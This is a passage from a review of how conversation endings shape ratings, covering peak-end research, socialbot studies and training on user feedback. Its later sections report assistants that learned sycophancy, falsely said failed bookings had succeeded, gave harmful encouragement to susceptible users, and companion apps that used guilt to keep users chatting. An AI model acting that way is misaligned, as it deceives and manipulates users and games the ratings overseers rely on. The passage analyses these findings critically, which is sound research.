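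The researchers explain the gap with the peak-end account described in the first section. This is an interpretation, because nobody asked the fans how they felt during the game and the analysis did not include whether their team won. The researchers also suggest two other explanations. Language models may score reviews with complaints too low because they learn from reviews in which complaints go with low scores. When the researchers instructed the model not to over-penalise minor complaints, its accuracy rose by about two percentage points. Fans may also rate generously out of politeness, or because they had chosen to spend the day there. The data are not enough to fully distinguish between these explanations.

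The ending is hard to fit into the peak-end account here. For most spectators, a ballpark visit ends with the slow walk to the exit and the queue to leave the car park, which are among the things they complained about before giving high scores. If endings explain the scores, the ending that counts must be the end of the game. That is plausible, since people came for the game, but a researcher who can pick the ending after seeing the scores can make the rule fit almost anything. The study suggests a better test, which is to check whether a game's result and late drama predict how far a fan's score exceeds the score their comment implies.

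Whatever the cause, the high score was of limited use for finding out what went wrong. The same researchers call it "fragile satisfaction" when fans rate the day highly but describe real trouble, and they recommend reading both answers together.

### Lengthening a procedure to improve the memory

A sweet or a friendly remark does the customer no harm, but the better ending in the 2003 colonoscopy trial consisted of extra minutes of discomfort that patients did not know had been added. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Richard Armitage of the University of Nottingham concludes that two of the standard principles of medical ethics favour doing this routinely, but that it is still wrong to do it without telling patients.

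The first argument in favour is health. Patients who remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant may be more willing to have another, and repeated examinations can catch cancer early. Armitage adds that they might also become more willing to have other unpleasant procedures, such as cervical screening, though he knows of no evidence for this. The second argument is fairness in the use of resources. Two extra minutes cost a clinic almost nothing, early disease is generally cheaper to treat, and the groups that now avoid screening most would have the most to gain.

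The health argument is weakly supported. It holds only if patients come back, and Armitage reports that those with the longer ending came back significantly more often. But as noted earlier, that result depended on a statistical adjustment.

His main objection concerns consent. Doctors need not explain everything, and patients routinely fast before surgery without being told why. But the more a decision is likely to matter to the patient, the more the doctor ought to disclose, and most people would think that extra pain with no immediate medical purpose matters. Yet if the doctor explains, the effect may vanish, much as a placebo can stop working once the patient knows what it is. A doctor who keeps quiet to protect the effect is substituting their own judgment for the patient's.

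Armitage argues that the practice cannot be defended as a nudge, which steers people's choices while leaving them free to refuse, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes cannot refuse them. He also rejects an appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a foreseeable bad effect. The act must not be wrong in itself, the doctor must not intend the harm even as a means, the good must be unattainable without the harm, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the good. In his view the practice fails the second condition, because the doctor intends the mild pain as a means to the better memory. It also fails the third, because there are other ways to bring patients back.

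The claim about intention is open to question. The memory improves because the last minutes are milder than those before, and painless last minutes would presumably work at least as well. A doctor who would happily remove the remaining discomfort is not using it as a tool. The claim about necessity is harder to answer. Better pain relief during the worst moments would lower both the peak and the total pain, and the meta-analysis that Armitage cites suggests that peaks may matter more than endings anyway.

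Weighing the harm against the benefit also depends on the patient. A few minutes of discomfort may seem trivial to the doctor but not to a particular patient, and the doctor cannot know without asking. Nobody has tested whether asking would spoil the effect. It might not, since knowing which trial was longer had little to do with the cold-water students' choices, but knowing the purpose could still make a difference. A trial could describe the option to every patient beforehand and randomise only those who agree to it, which would both test the effect and settle the consent problem.

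The dispute about consent involves another, about whether the better memory is a benefit at all. On the Benthamite view from the first section, the longer procedure is worse, while Kahneman and Riis hold that memories matter in their own right. The two views are closer than they look, because remembering and dreading are also experiences and belong in the total. Three extra minutes at 2 on a ten-point pain scale would add six point-minutes of discomfort. The better memory would offset all of it if it made the patient's dread before the next appointment a tenth of a point milder for one hour. This assumes that dread and pain share a scale, and the trial did not measure dread. Still, a memory that lasts for years could plausibly outweigh a few minutes of discomfort.

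The memory may also benefit people through what it leads them to do. The colonoscopy is a favourable case, because a patient who comes back gets an examination that is good for them, and the doctor gains little from the deception. In the traveller's chat, a warm goodbye adds no discomfort, so the objection about harm doesn't apply. But the rail company gains from the higher score, and the kinder memory may bring the traveller back to an assistant that never changed her ticket.

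## Chatbots rated when the conversation ends, 2017 to 2026

One large collection of conversation ratings comes from bots built for casual conversation rather than customer service or sales. In 2017 Amazon held the first Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots" that chatted about sport, politics, films and other everyday topics through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Members of the public talked to the bots, and when a chat ended, the platform asked them to answer "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

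The question asks about a feeling, and Schwarz would expect people to answer that part from their current mood. It also asks about a future chat, which people probably judge by what they remember of the last one. A user could therefore give a 5 to a bot that got most of its facts wrong.

*Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning bot. In one month the bot had 160,210 conversations of three or more turns, and users rated 43 per cent of them. The ratings averaged 3.65 with a standard deviation of 1.40, which is wide for a five-point scale. Forty per cent were 5, and 23 per cent were 1 or 2.

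Longer chats tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only .14. What happened in a chat mattered more than its length. Among chats of 36 to 50 turns, the bot's software classified users as engaged in 62.5 per cent of topics when they later gave a 5, and in 28.6 per cent when they gave a 1 or 2.

More than half of the chats have no rating, and the people who give one may differ from those who don't. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) studied this with an experimental Amazon bot that offered users a story about a party. Of 760 users, 532 agreed to hear it. Among those who agreed, 44 per cent rated the conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who declined. The average rating was 3.63 among those who agreed and 3.00 among those who declined. Enjoying the story may have raised ratings, but people who agree to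 hear a bot's story are also likely to enjoy talking to bots. The questions in the story also measured personality. More agreeable users gave higher ratings, though agreeableness and extraversion together explained under 5 per cent of the variation in ratings.

### Tartan's goodbye

The Alexa Prize also produced a comparison of two ways to end a chat. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes a socialbot that Carnegie Mellon University entered in the 2018 competition, where it peaked at fourth place. Amazon required the bot to end the chat at once, without another word, when its intent classifier (software that sorts what people say into categories such as "yes" or "stop") detected that a user wanted to leave. Users often had trouble getting out, presumably because the classifier missed many of their requests. The team therefore wrote a goodbye script. When the script detected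 that a user wanted to leave, the bot said it sounded as if they didn't want to talk any more, asked whether they would like to stop, and exchanged some pleasantries before ending the chat.

Users rated chats that ended with the script 11 per cent higher than chats that Amazon's classifier cut off. Larionov and colleagues write that the two groups were otherwise indistinguishable, and conclude that the script caused the difference. They doubt that it made the conversations any better. They think opinions of a conversation depend heavily on its most recent part, so a positive ending makes the whole seem more pleasant and natural.

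The size of the gain is believable. An 11 per cent gain on an average rating between 3 and 3.65 is about 0.33 to 0.40 points. If Tartan's ratings varied as much as Sounding Board's, the gain is around a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the effects of the longer colonoscopy ending and the chocolate in the classroom.

The causal claim is much weaker, because users got an ending based on how they asked to leave, not at random. Someone who says "stop" may be fed up, while someone who says she has to make dinner may have enjoyed the chat. In July 2018 the bot logged 17,894 utterances under Amazon's stop label and 5,116 under "conclude", which probably covers some of the less direct ways of leaving. The two groups of chats could match in length and topic and still differ in how annoyed users were by the end, and Larionov and colleagues don't list the features they compared.

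Some users in the cut-off group may also have tried to leave earlier. A user who says "I think I'm done", gets a question about films in reply and then says "stop" would end up in that group, with another reason to give a low rating. If this happened, the script's advantage would come partly from letting people leave when they first asked, which improves the service but has little to do with pleasantries.

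The script may also have changed who gave a rating. Suppose half of users are pleased and would give a 5, and the other half are displeased and would give a 2. If 40 per cent of each half answer the rating question, the average is 3.5. If a friendly exchange at the end raises that share to 60 per cent among the pleased users but leaves it at 40 per cent among the others, the average rises 9 per cent to 3.8, even though no one is more satisfied with the chat.

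Even if the script caused the whole gain, that would not show that users gave the ending extra weight. If users simply averaged their experience of the whole chat, a pleasant goodbye would still raise the rating of a very short one, and 43 per cent of Sounding Board's chats had fewer than ten turns. To distinguish a recency effect from averaging, researchers would need the gains for short and long chats separately.

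### Users in a great mood

Tartan also began each chat by asking users how they were, and the software sorted their answers by mood. Users who said they felt great rated their chats more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than users who said they were unhappy. That difference is about one standard deviation, the same size as the gap between sunny and rainy days in the 1983 telephone study.

The comparison is between the two extremes, though, and users in a great mood were about seven times as common as unhappy ones. If every user had belonged to one of these two groups, mood would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings. That is still a lot for one question at the start of a chat, but the gap may not come from people mistaking their mood for their opinion of the bot. Cheerful users may cooperate more and so get a better conversation, and agreeable people may be more likely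 both to say "great" and to give a 5.

Opening mood could not easily explain the result for the goodbye script. Even if one user in eight was unhappy in the cut-off group and none was in the script group, the 1.4-point gap would create a difference of only about 0.18 points, around half of what the team found. Users' mood by the end of the chat is more likely to have distorted the result, and the opening question did not measure that.

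### Which turns count most

Larionov and colleagues tested which part of a chat mattered more by training a model on 15,576 rated conversations to predict the user's rating from the words. Its typical error was 1.04 points when it used the whole conversation, 1.24 with only the second half and 1.44 with only the first.

These errors can be compared with the error of a program that ignored the chat and always guessed the average rating, which would equal the standard deviation of the ratings. If that was near Sounding Board's 1.40, the first half of a chat did not help predict the rating by itself, the second half alone explained about a fifth of the variation, and the whole chat explained about 45 per cent. The first half would then have been useful only when the model also had the second.

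This does not show that users forgot the beginning. Larionov and colleagues point out that the opening was more scripted, and that a breakdown that makes someone leave has to happen at the end. Users also tend to reveal their opinion as they leave. If someone's last message is "this is boring", the model can predict a low rating from those words, but the boredom may have built up from the start.

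Later researchers measured people's opinion of each reply directly. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk to one of four chatbots while playing an assigned character. After each of the bot's six messages, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end gave the bot scores from 1 to 5. When the researchers used the turn ratings to predict the final scores, later turns generally carried more weight, which they call a possible recency bias.

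This is only a possibility, because the regression used roughly 270 chats and the opening turns were mostly greetings, which are hard to judge. Noisy ratings get smaller weights in a regression, so a greeting that people rate more or less at random will seem not to matter, even if they fully counted it in their overall rating. In a separate test, workers chose between two bots' replies at each turn, and the better bot's advantage was also smaller in the first turn or two.

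Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found something similar for conversations with a goal. They took 40 conversations in which one person helped another choose a film, and treated the person making recommendations as the system. Thirty-two crowdworkers who had not taken part rated three selected replies from each conversation, then the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than success in earlier turns. About one in nine of the workers' written explanations mentioned success at the end, and one said the system had finally found a good film.

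The ending was also the outcome here, because the purpose of the conversation was to find a film the person would agree to watch, and once they had found one there was little reason to go on. The raters were also satisfied overall with 64 per cent of the conversations they had marked as inefficient, which is how anyone who cared only about results would judge them.

The opposite pattern appeared in conversational search, where people look for information by asking questions in a chat. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* used the weighted sum of turn ratings described in the first section, which predicted overall satisfaction slightly better when early turns counted for more. Fifty-one people brought their own questions to a chat in which another person played the search system, producing 1,131 conversations. The researchers then predicted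 which of two conversations by the same user was satisfying and which was not. Using users' own ratings of each turn, the predictions were correct 86.3 per cent of the time with equal weights and 87.4 per cent with unequal weights.

| | Conversation | Who rated it | Parts that weighed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larionov and colleagues | Small talk with a voice bot | Users | Second half |
| Smith and colleagues | Small talk in an assigned character | Paid workers who took part | Later turns |
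| Siro and colleagues | Film recommendations between two people | Paid workers who did not take part | Final turn, if it succeeded |
| *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* | Questions to a person acting as a search system | Users | Early turns |

The simplest explanation is that the important moment comes at a different point in each kind of conversation. Small talk opens with greetings, a conversation about finding a film ends when one is found, and someone with a question to look up usually asks it first. These search conversations were also very short, averaging about three replies from the system, so the first reply probably answered the main question and the rest dealt with follow-ups. If so, people may give no special weight to any position in the conversation.

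The rating procedure may also have contributed. After the chat, the search users went back over it and rated every reply in order before rating the whole, which would have refreshed their memory of the beginning. Ariely and Zauberman found that rating an experience part by part weakens the effect of order. However, the workers in the chatbot experiment also rated every reply, during the chat, and late turns still counted for more. The search users' review also ended with the last reply, so it could explain why late turns had no advantage, but not why early ones did.

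Early turns might actually affect the overall rating more. Smith and colleagues cite older psychology on the primacy effect, in which the earliest information shapes an overall judgment most, and on recency, which is stronger when people judge without delay. Reviewing every turn puts a delay between the last reply and the overall rating, which could weaken recency. People may also have formed an early view of the human helper's competence and kept it, as they do with strangers.

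None of the four studies tested the same reply at different points in a conversation, so they cannot separate the effect of a turn's position from that of its content. All of these results are consistent with the traveller's rating of her chat depending mostly on the turn where she learns whether she can change her ticket, wherever that turn comes.

### Cheerful bots and cheerful people

In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2023) tested whether a cheerful tone improves customer service ratings when the agent is a machine. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* describes their three experiments. The cheerful agents used words such as "delighted", "happy" and "excited", and more exclamation marks.

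In one experiment, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human or a chatbot, either cheerful or neutral. Cheerfulness improved ratings of service and satisfaction when the agent was human but had no effect when it was a bot.

In another experiment, which used only bots, 88 people imagined returning a textbook, chatted with a cheerful or neutral bot, and then answered questions about whether they wanted a social relationship with a service agent or just a transaction. Those who wanted a social relationship tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, but it made the experience worse for those who wanted a transaction. The final experiment, with 177 undergraduates, examined why. Customers don't expect a machine to have feelings and can react badly when it claims to.

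A cheerful bot could therefore please some customers and irritate others, and the average would not show either effect. The effect may depend on who makes the gesture, as with the smiling faces on restaurant bills.

However, the samples were small, with 155 people split into four groups of about 39. An experiment of that size would detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, about what Tartan's goodbye seemed to produce, only about one time in five. So "no effect" for bots suggests a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. In the textbook experiment, people described what they wanted from an agent after they had met the bot, which may have influenced their answers.

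In a doctoral thesis, Sheehan found that customers responded well to interjections (short exclamations such as "oh" or "wow") from both people and chatbots, partly because the agent seemed to be in a good mood and partly because they felt it was listening. This may be compatible with the less favorable result above, because an interjection responds to something the customer has just said, whereas a bot that says it is "delighted" to help is describing feelings the customer doubts it has.

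Neither line of research tested endings separately, because the tone ran through the whole chat. If the results carry over to endings, a goodbye that refers to the traveller's trip might please her more than one in which the assistant claims to have loved talking to her. But she came for a transaction, so she may prefer a goodbye with neither.

### Assistants built on language models

Tartan relied mostly on scripts and replies it looked up, and its conversations often broke down. Assistants built on large language models write a new reply each time and hold much better conversations, so users rating them weigh the ending against a different kind of conversation.

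Chatbot scores also tend to start higher. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people either used an ordinary search or chatted with one of five language models, then rated their overall experience from 1 to 5 in an exit survey. Ratings averaged 4.03 to 4.16 in the four chat conditions and 3.85 for search. Replacing search with a conversation thus raised the score by 0.18 to 0.31 points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Tartan's team attributed an increase of about the same size to a few polite sentences. That makes their causal claim a little harder to believe, although politeness may raise ratings more among people who have just struggled to leave a chat.

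Much recent work uses a model to judge each reply instead of using a final score. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score every reply in real programming conversations from 1 to 5, and manual checks agreed with the scores in over 87 per cent of cases. The human reviewers treated the user's next message, such as thanks or a complaint about an error, as evidence of how satisfied the user was. The last reply has no next message, so the method has the least evidence where a recency effect would be strongest. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* also deals with single replies and leaves interactive multi-turn conversations to future work.

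*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, includes two controls that Tartan lacked. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 9 before each session, so the researchers can account for starting mood. Both versions of the chatbot also used the same scripted closing, so its wording can't explain a difference between them. The closing told participants that they could end the chat if they were feeling better or wanted to stop.

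The closing still depended on what was said in the chat. The software added it when the chatbot's reply contained a phrase such as "if this helped", or when the participant had written something like "not helping". It could therefore reach people who had just improved and people who were about to give up, so anyone who compared sessions with and without it would have the same problem as Tartan's team.

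An older experiment with a virtual agent did use random assignment. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched videos about the agent with either a positive or a negative peak and ending, then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give it. Those who saw the positive version offered 512 yen on average and the others 409, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The result was only just significant (p = .039), and the videos changed the peak and the ending together. Participants also watched the agent rather than talking to it, so the result suggests only that people's generosity towards a machine can depend on how a story about it peaks and ends.

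*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (Yamamoto, 2024) tests a chatbot that ends its answers with hints instead of full conclusions, like television cliffhangers, to make people curious. Peppercorn's *the power of goodbye* describes personalised closing messages that the company writes to shape what customers remember. Peppercorn says the approach is already producing strong results for customer satisfaction, but this is a seller's claim about its own product and weaker evidence than Tartan's comparison.

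Studies since 2018 have again linked late turns to overall ratings, using better chatbots, but they still don't separate the effect of a turn's position from that of its content. The link between ratings and users' personalities has also held up. None of the language-model studies described above varied only the closing message, as a randomized test of closings would.

A goodbye script may also reach few people now. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is mainly about apps that use manipulative replies to keep users from leaving, but it also measures how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They did so in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with the casual chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5 per cent of 20,810 on the app Flourish, and 11.8 per cent of 2,198 in a study of loneliness. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than 50 per cent of the most engaged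 ones.

In most chats the user just stops typing, so people who say goodbye are unusual and probably like the bot more than most. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between chats with and without a farewell. When users leave without saying goodbye, the ending is the assistant's final answer, including any compliment or good wishes at the bottom, and the assistant cannot know in advance which message that will be.

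## Why training on end-of-conversation ratings rewards upbeat endings

A company that relies on conversation ratings may misjudge how good its assistant is. If it also trains the assistant on those ratings, the assistant learns to do more of whatever raises them, including things that don't help anyone.

### From a score to a changed assistant

To train an assistant on ratings, a company usually collects them and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant to write more like the high-scoring ones. The company needs the reward model because users rate only a small share of replies and training produces far more text than people could read.

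*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model on the hearts that users gave to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press on a reply to add a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. The team therefore selected a million replies so that 10 per cent had hearts, which gave the reward model more positive examples. For each reply, the model received up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply and whether the user had added a heart. It learned to estimate the probability that a new reply would get a heart.

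During training, the assistant wrote four replies to each message, and the software used the highest-scoring one to update the assistant. A penalty limited how far the assistant could drift from the original model.

Training on the best of four replies can turn a small difference in scores into a habit. In a hypothetical case, one reply in ten ends with a warm line, and the reward model scores those replies slightly higher than others that are just as good. At least one of the four replies will have a warm line 34 per cent of the time, so after one round of training on the winners, about a third of all replies will end with one. After a second round the share is 81 per cent, and after a third it is nearly 100 per cent. Real replies differ in many other ways that affect their scores, and the penalty slows any change, so a real assistant would pick up the habit more slowly.

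A conversation rating gives one score to many replies, so the company has to decide which replies to credit. If it gives every reply the same score, an early misreading gets some of the credit for a kind goodbye. If it gives the score only to the last reply, the goodbye gets the credit for all the earlier help. The company could also have the reward model read the whole conversation and learn which parts predict the score, as the model trained on Tartan's conversations did.

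### Satisfied users get warmer goodbyes

People who get what they came for often say thank you, and the assistant replies warmly, while those who don't get it tend to leave. Warm endings will therefore be more common in highly rated conversations even if they have no effect on anyone's rating.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied. Of these, 80 per cent would give a thumbs up and 30 per cent say goodbye. Of the other 400, 20 per cent would give a thumbs up and 5 per cent say goodbye. The assistant always answers a goodbye warmly.

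| | Conversations | Thumbs up | Share with thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm goodbye | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| No goodbye | 800 | 412 | 51.5% |

In this example, the warm goodbye had no effect on ratings, yet conversations that have one are far more likely to get a thumbs up. A reward model trained on these conversations would likely learn to associate warmth with high ratings, even without any peak-end effect or lift in mood. If those effects are real, they strengthen the correlation.

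This distorts training if the reward model links high ratings to the assistant's warm words, because a reply with warm words will then score higher than one without them, even when the user is still waiting for an answer. The model's input also includes the user's last message, and linking high ratings to the user's "thank you" does no harm, because all four candidate replies follow the same message and their scores rise equally. If a warm reply follows every thank-you in the data, the data fit both links equally well.

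Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that reward models trained on users' reactions gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply. They also found an "ending bias". Users typically gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They link this to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

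Users also often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Asking the traveller with the train ticket whether she wanted a refund or a later train would have prevented the misreading, but a reward model of this kind would have scored that question poorly.

### Any reply may be the last

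Most users leave without saying goodbye, so any reply may be the last one they read before rating the conversation. Training on these ratings therefore rewards upbeat closing lines in every reply.

The assistant pays for this in clutter. Suppose that a conversation has ten replies and that the assistant ends each of them with a warm line. The last line raises the rating by b points, and each of the other nine lowers it by c points because it is one more thing to read. The habit raises the rating overall if

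b > 9c

In the first section, the traveller's warm closing raised her score by 0.52. At that rate, the habit raises the average score as long as each unnecessary line lowers a score by less than about 0.06 of a point. A short "Hope that helps!" could easily lower it by less.

The way companies train assistants can remove even this small penalty. To avoid the complexity of simulating whole conversations, Nie and colleagues gave the assistant a fixed piece of an earlier conversation and trained it only on the next reply. The reward model therefore scores every reply as if the conversation stopped there, so any annoyance that a warm line causes three turns later does not affect the score.

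Habits can also spread within a conversation, because assistants imitate the style of their own earlier turns. Nie and colleagues tried to curb emoji overuse by deleting emojis from the reward model's input. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that a model can pick up a habit from the conversation history and amplify it. If cheerful closings spread the same way, an assistant that has ended three replies with one will probably end the fourth with one too, even if closings have no effect on the reward.

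### A repaired mistake or a warm goodbye

A developer would like training to reward fixing mistakes more than adding pleasantries. An invented conversation shows when training would reward pleasantries more. The user's feelings over ten turns, on a scale from 0 to 10 with 5 as neutral, are 6, 6, 7, 3, 6, 6, 7, 5, 6 and 4. The average is 5.6. With the best turn (7) as the peak and the last turn (4) as the end, the peak-end average is 5.5.

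The assistant could improve this conversation by handling the fourth turn properly, which would raise that turn's score from 3 to 6. Or it could leave the mistake alone and add a friendly closing as an eleventh turn.

| | Average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Fourth turn repaired | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Closing felt as 8 | 5.82 | 8.0 |
| Closing felt as 6 | 5.64 | 6.5 |

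Someone who remembers the conversation purely by its average would prefer the repair. Someone who follows the peak-end rule would not notice the repair at all, since the fourth turn was neither the peak nor the end. Most people probably fall in between, with a memory that works roughly like

remembered value = (1 − w) × average + w × peak-end average

where w is the weight on the peak-end average. The repair beats the closing felt as 8 by 0.08 on the average, and the closing beats the repair by 2.5 on the peak-end average. The closing therefore wins once w exceeds 0.08 / (0.08 + 2.5), or about 3 per cent. For the closing felt as 6, the same calculation gives about 21 per cent.

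A closing felt as 8 is hard to believe, because the user would have to enjoy the goodbye more than any of the help. A closing felt as 6 is more realistic, and the evidence on memory does not rule out a weight of 21 per cent. In the weekly mood data for good feelings, the last day had about a quarter of the weight, the average about three quarters and the peak none. With those weights, the remembered value is 5.45 for the repair and 5.72 for the closing felt as 6. However, those data came from people recalling a week, not a chat.

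The example also depends on what counts as the peak. The 3 could be the peak, because it is as far from neutral as the 7 and bad moments tend to stand out in memory. In that case, the original peak-end average is 3.5, and the repair raises it to 5.5. The closing felt as 8 still beats the repair at about 3 per cent, because it becomes the new peak. The closing felt as 6 gives a peak-end average of 4.5, so it can never beat the repair.

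Most closings are a line at the end of an answer rather than a separate turn. If such a line lifted the tenth turn from 4 to 5, the average would be 5.7 and the peak-end average 6.0, which would beat the repair only if w, the weight on the peak-end average, were above about 29 per cent. Repairs often improve later turns. If the user's last turn was a 4 because she never got her answer, fixing the fourth turn might raise the last one to 6 as well. The average would then be 6.1 and the peak-end average 6.5, which is at least as good as adding a separate closing turn that felt like a 6, whatever the value of w.

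These numbers suggest a weaker incentive than the simplest version of the peak-end rule would predict. Still, training tends to produce the easy improvements first, and a friendly closing sentence that fits almost any conversation is easier to learn than a repair, which requires the assistant to understand what a particular user meant.

### Hearts and learned farewells

Han and colleagues at Meta tested three versions of their assistant that differed only in the weight training gave to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 for all three. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28 per cent more. About ten messages in 10,000 get a heart, so a 28 per cent increase raises that to roughly 13.

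The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the assistant began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

This is the closest anyone has come to observing an assistant learn upbeat endings. The team had noticed that users often add a heart to end a conversation on a good note, so farewells had a disproportionate share of the hearts in the training data. Training also used a separate set of messages for each reward, so replies to the heart-reward messages earned nothing extra for being helpful, and few other replies could score as well as a cheerful farewell.

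However, a heart rates a single reply, and the team treated the repeated farewells as a sign of excessive training, which they controlled by balancing the rewards. The broader claim that an assistant trained on scores for whole conversations will learn to end them cheerfully is still an inference from this result, the ending bias in users' reactions and the evidence that endings affect memory. The signals that Meta and OpenAI describe using all concern single replies.

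Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with loyalty. New users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. As with the warm goodbyes, this could be because people who like a chatbot both add hearts and come back.

Nie and colleagues concluded in 2026 that users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct training reward. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for choosing which replies to put in the training data. They set this limit partly because of a problem with their twelfth version. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the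 time, but in live use the depth of engagement was 2.9 per cent lower. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded a late high point. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a chatbot reward based on whether the most positive moment of a conversation came after the most negative one, since the idea was that people's mood should improve as they talk. A last-minute compliment would meet that condition as well as real help would, if it were the most positive moment.

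### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings affecting an assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

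OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a forum post, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

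OpenAI does not claim to have isolated the cause. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company thinks fresher data and new ways of using memory may have contributed. The case shows that a signal from users' ratings can plausibly tip a major assistant towards pleasing people, but it is not evidence about endings, because OpenAI does not discuss closing lines.

The episode is better evidence of how easily a company can miss the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal OpenAI had just added to training. When an assistant has learned to earn a certain kind of rating, a rise in that rating is weak evidence that it has improved.

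OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the trial results look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

### Simulated users who reward the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training relies on ratings that users give too easily. They trained assistants in four settings, including therapy-style conversations and help with bookings, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users.

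The booking setting resembles the traveller's chat. Simulated users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They gave worse ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A rating given at the airport would have penalised the lie, but these users rated the assistant before they could find out.

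In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant replaced its lies with subtler steering. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

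These results concern much worse behaviour than a cheerful sign-off. They suggest that training will produce whatever behaviour makes a user happy at the moment of rating, even if the user is worse off later. But the researchers designed some of their simulated users to reward bad advice, and real users may be harder to fool. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, so the experiments could not test whether the ending counts for more than the middle. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour.

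### Time spent rewards a delayed goodbye

Training on time spent instead of ratings gives an assistant a different incentive at the end of a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined how six companion apps, which offer AI friends or partners, respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 1,200 farewell replies, 200 from each app, and two researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure or a hint that the user would miss something.

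The audit found manipulation in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's, or 37.4 per cent across the five. It found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The audit does not show how the apps came to reply this way. Their developers may have trained them to increase the time users spend on the app, or written manipulative replies into the characters' instructions.

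An experiment then tested whether these replies work. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
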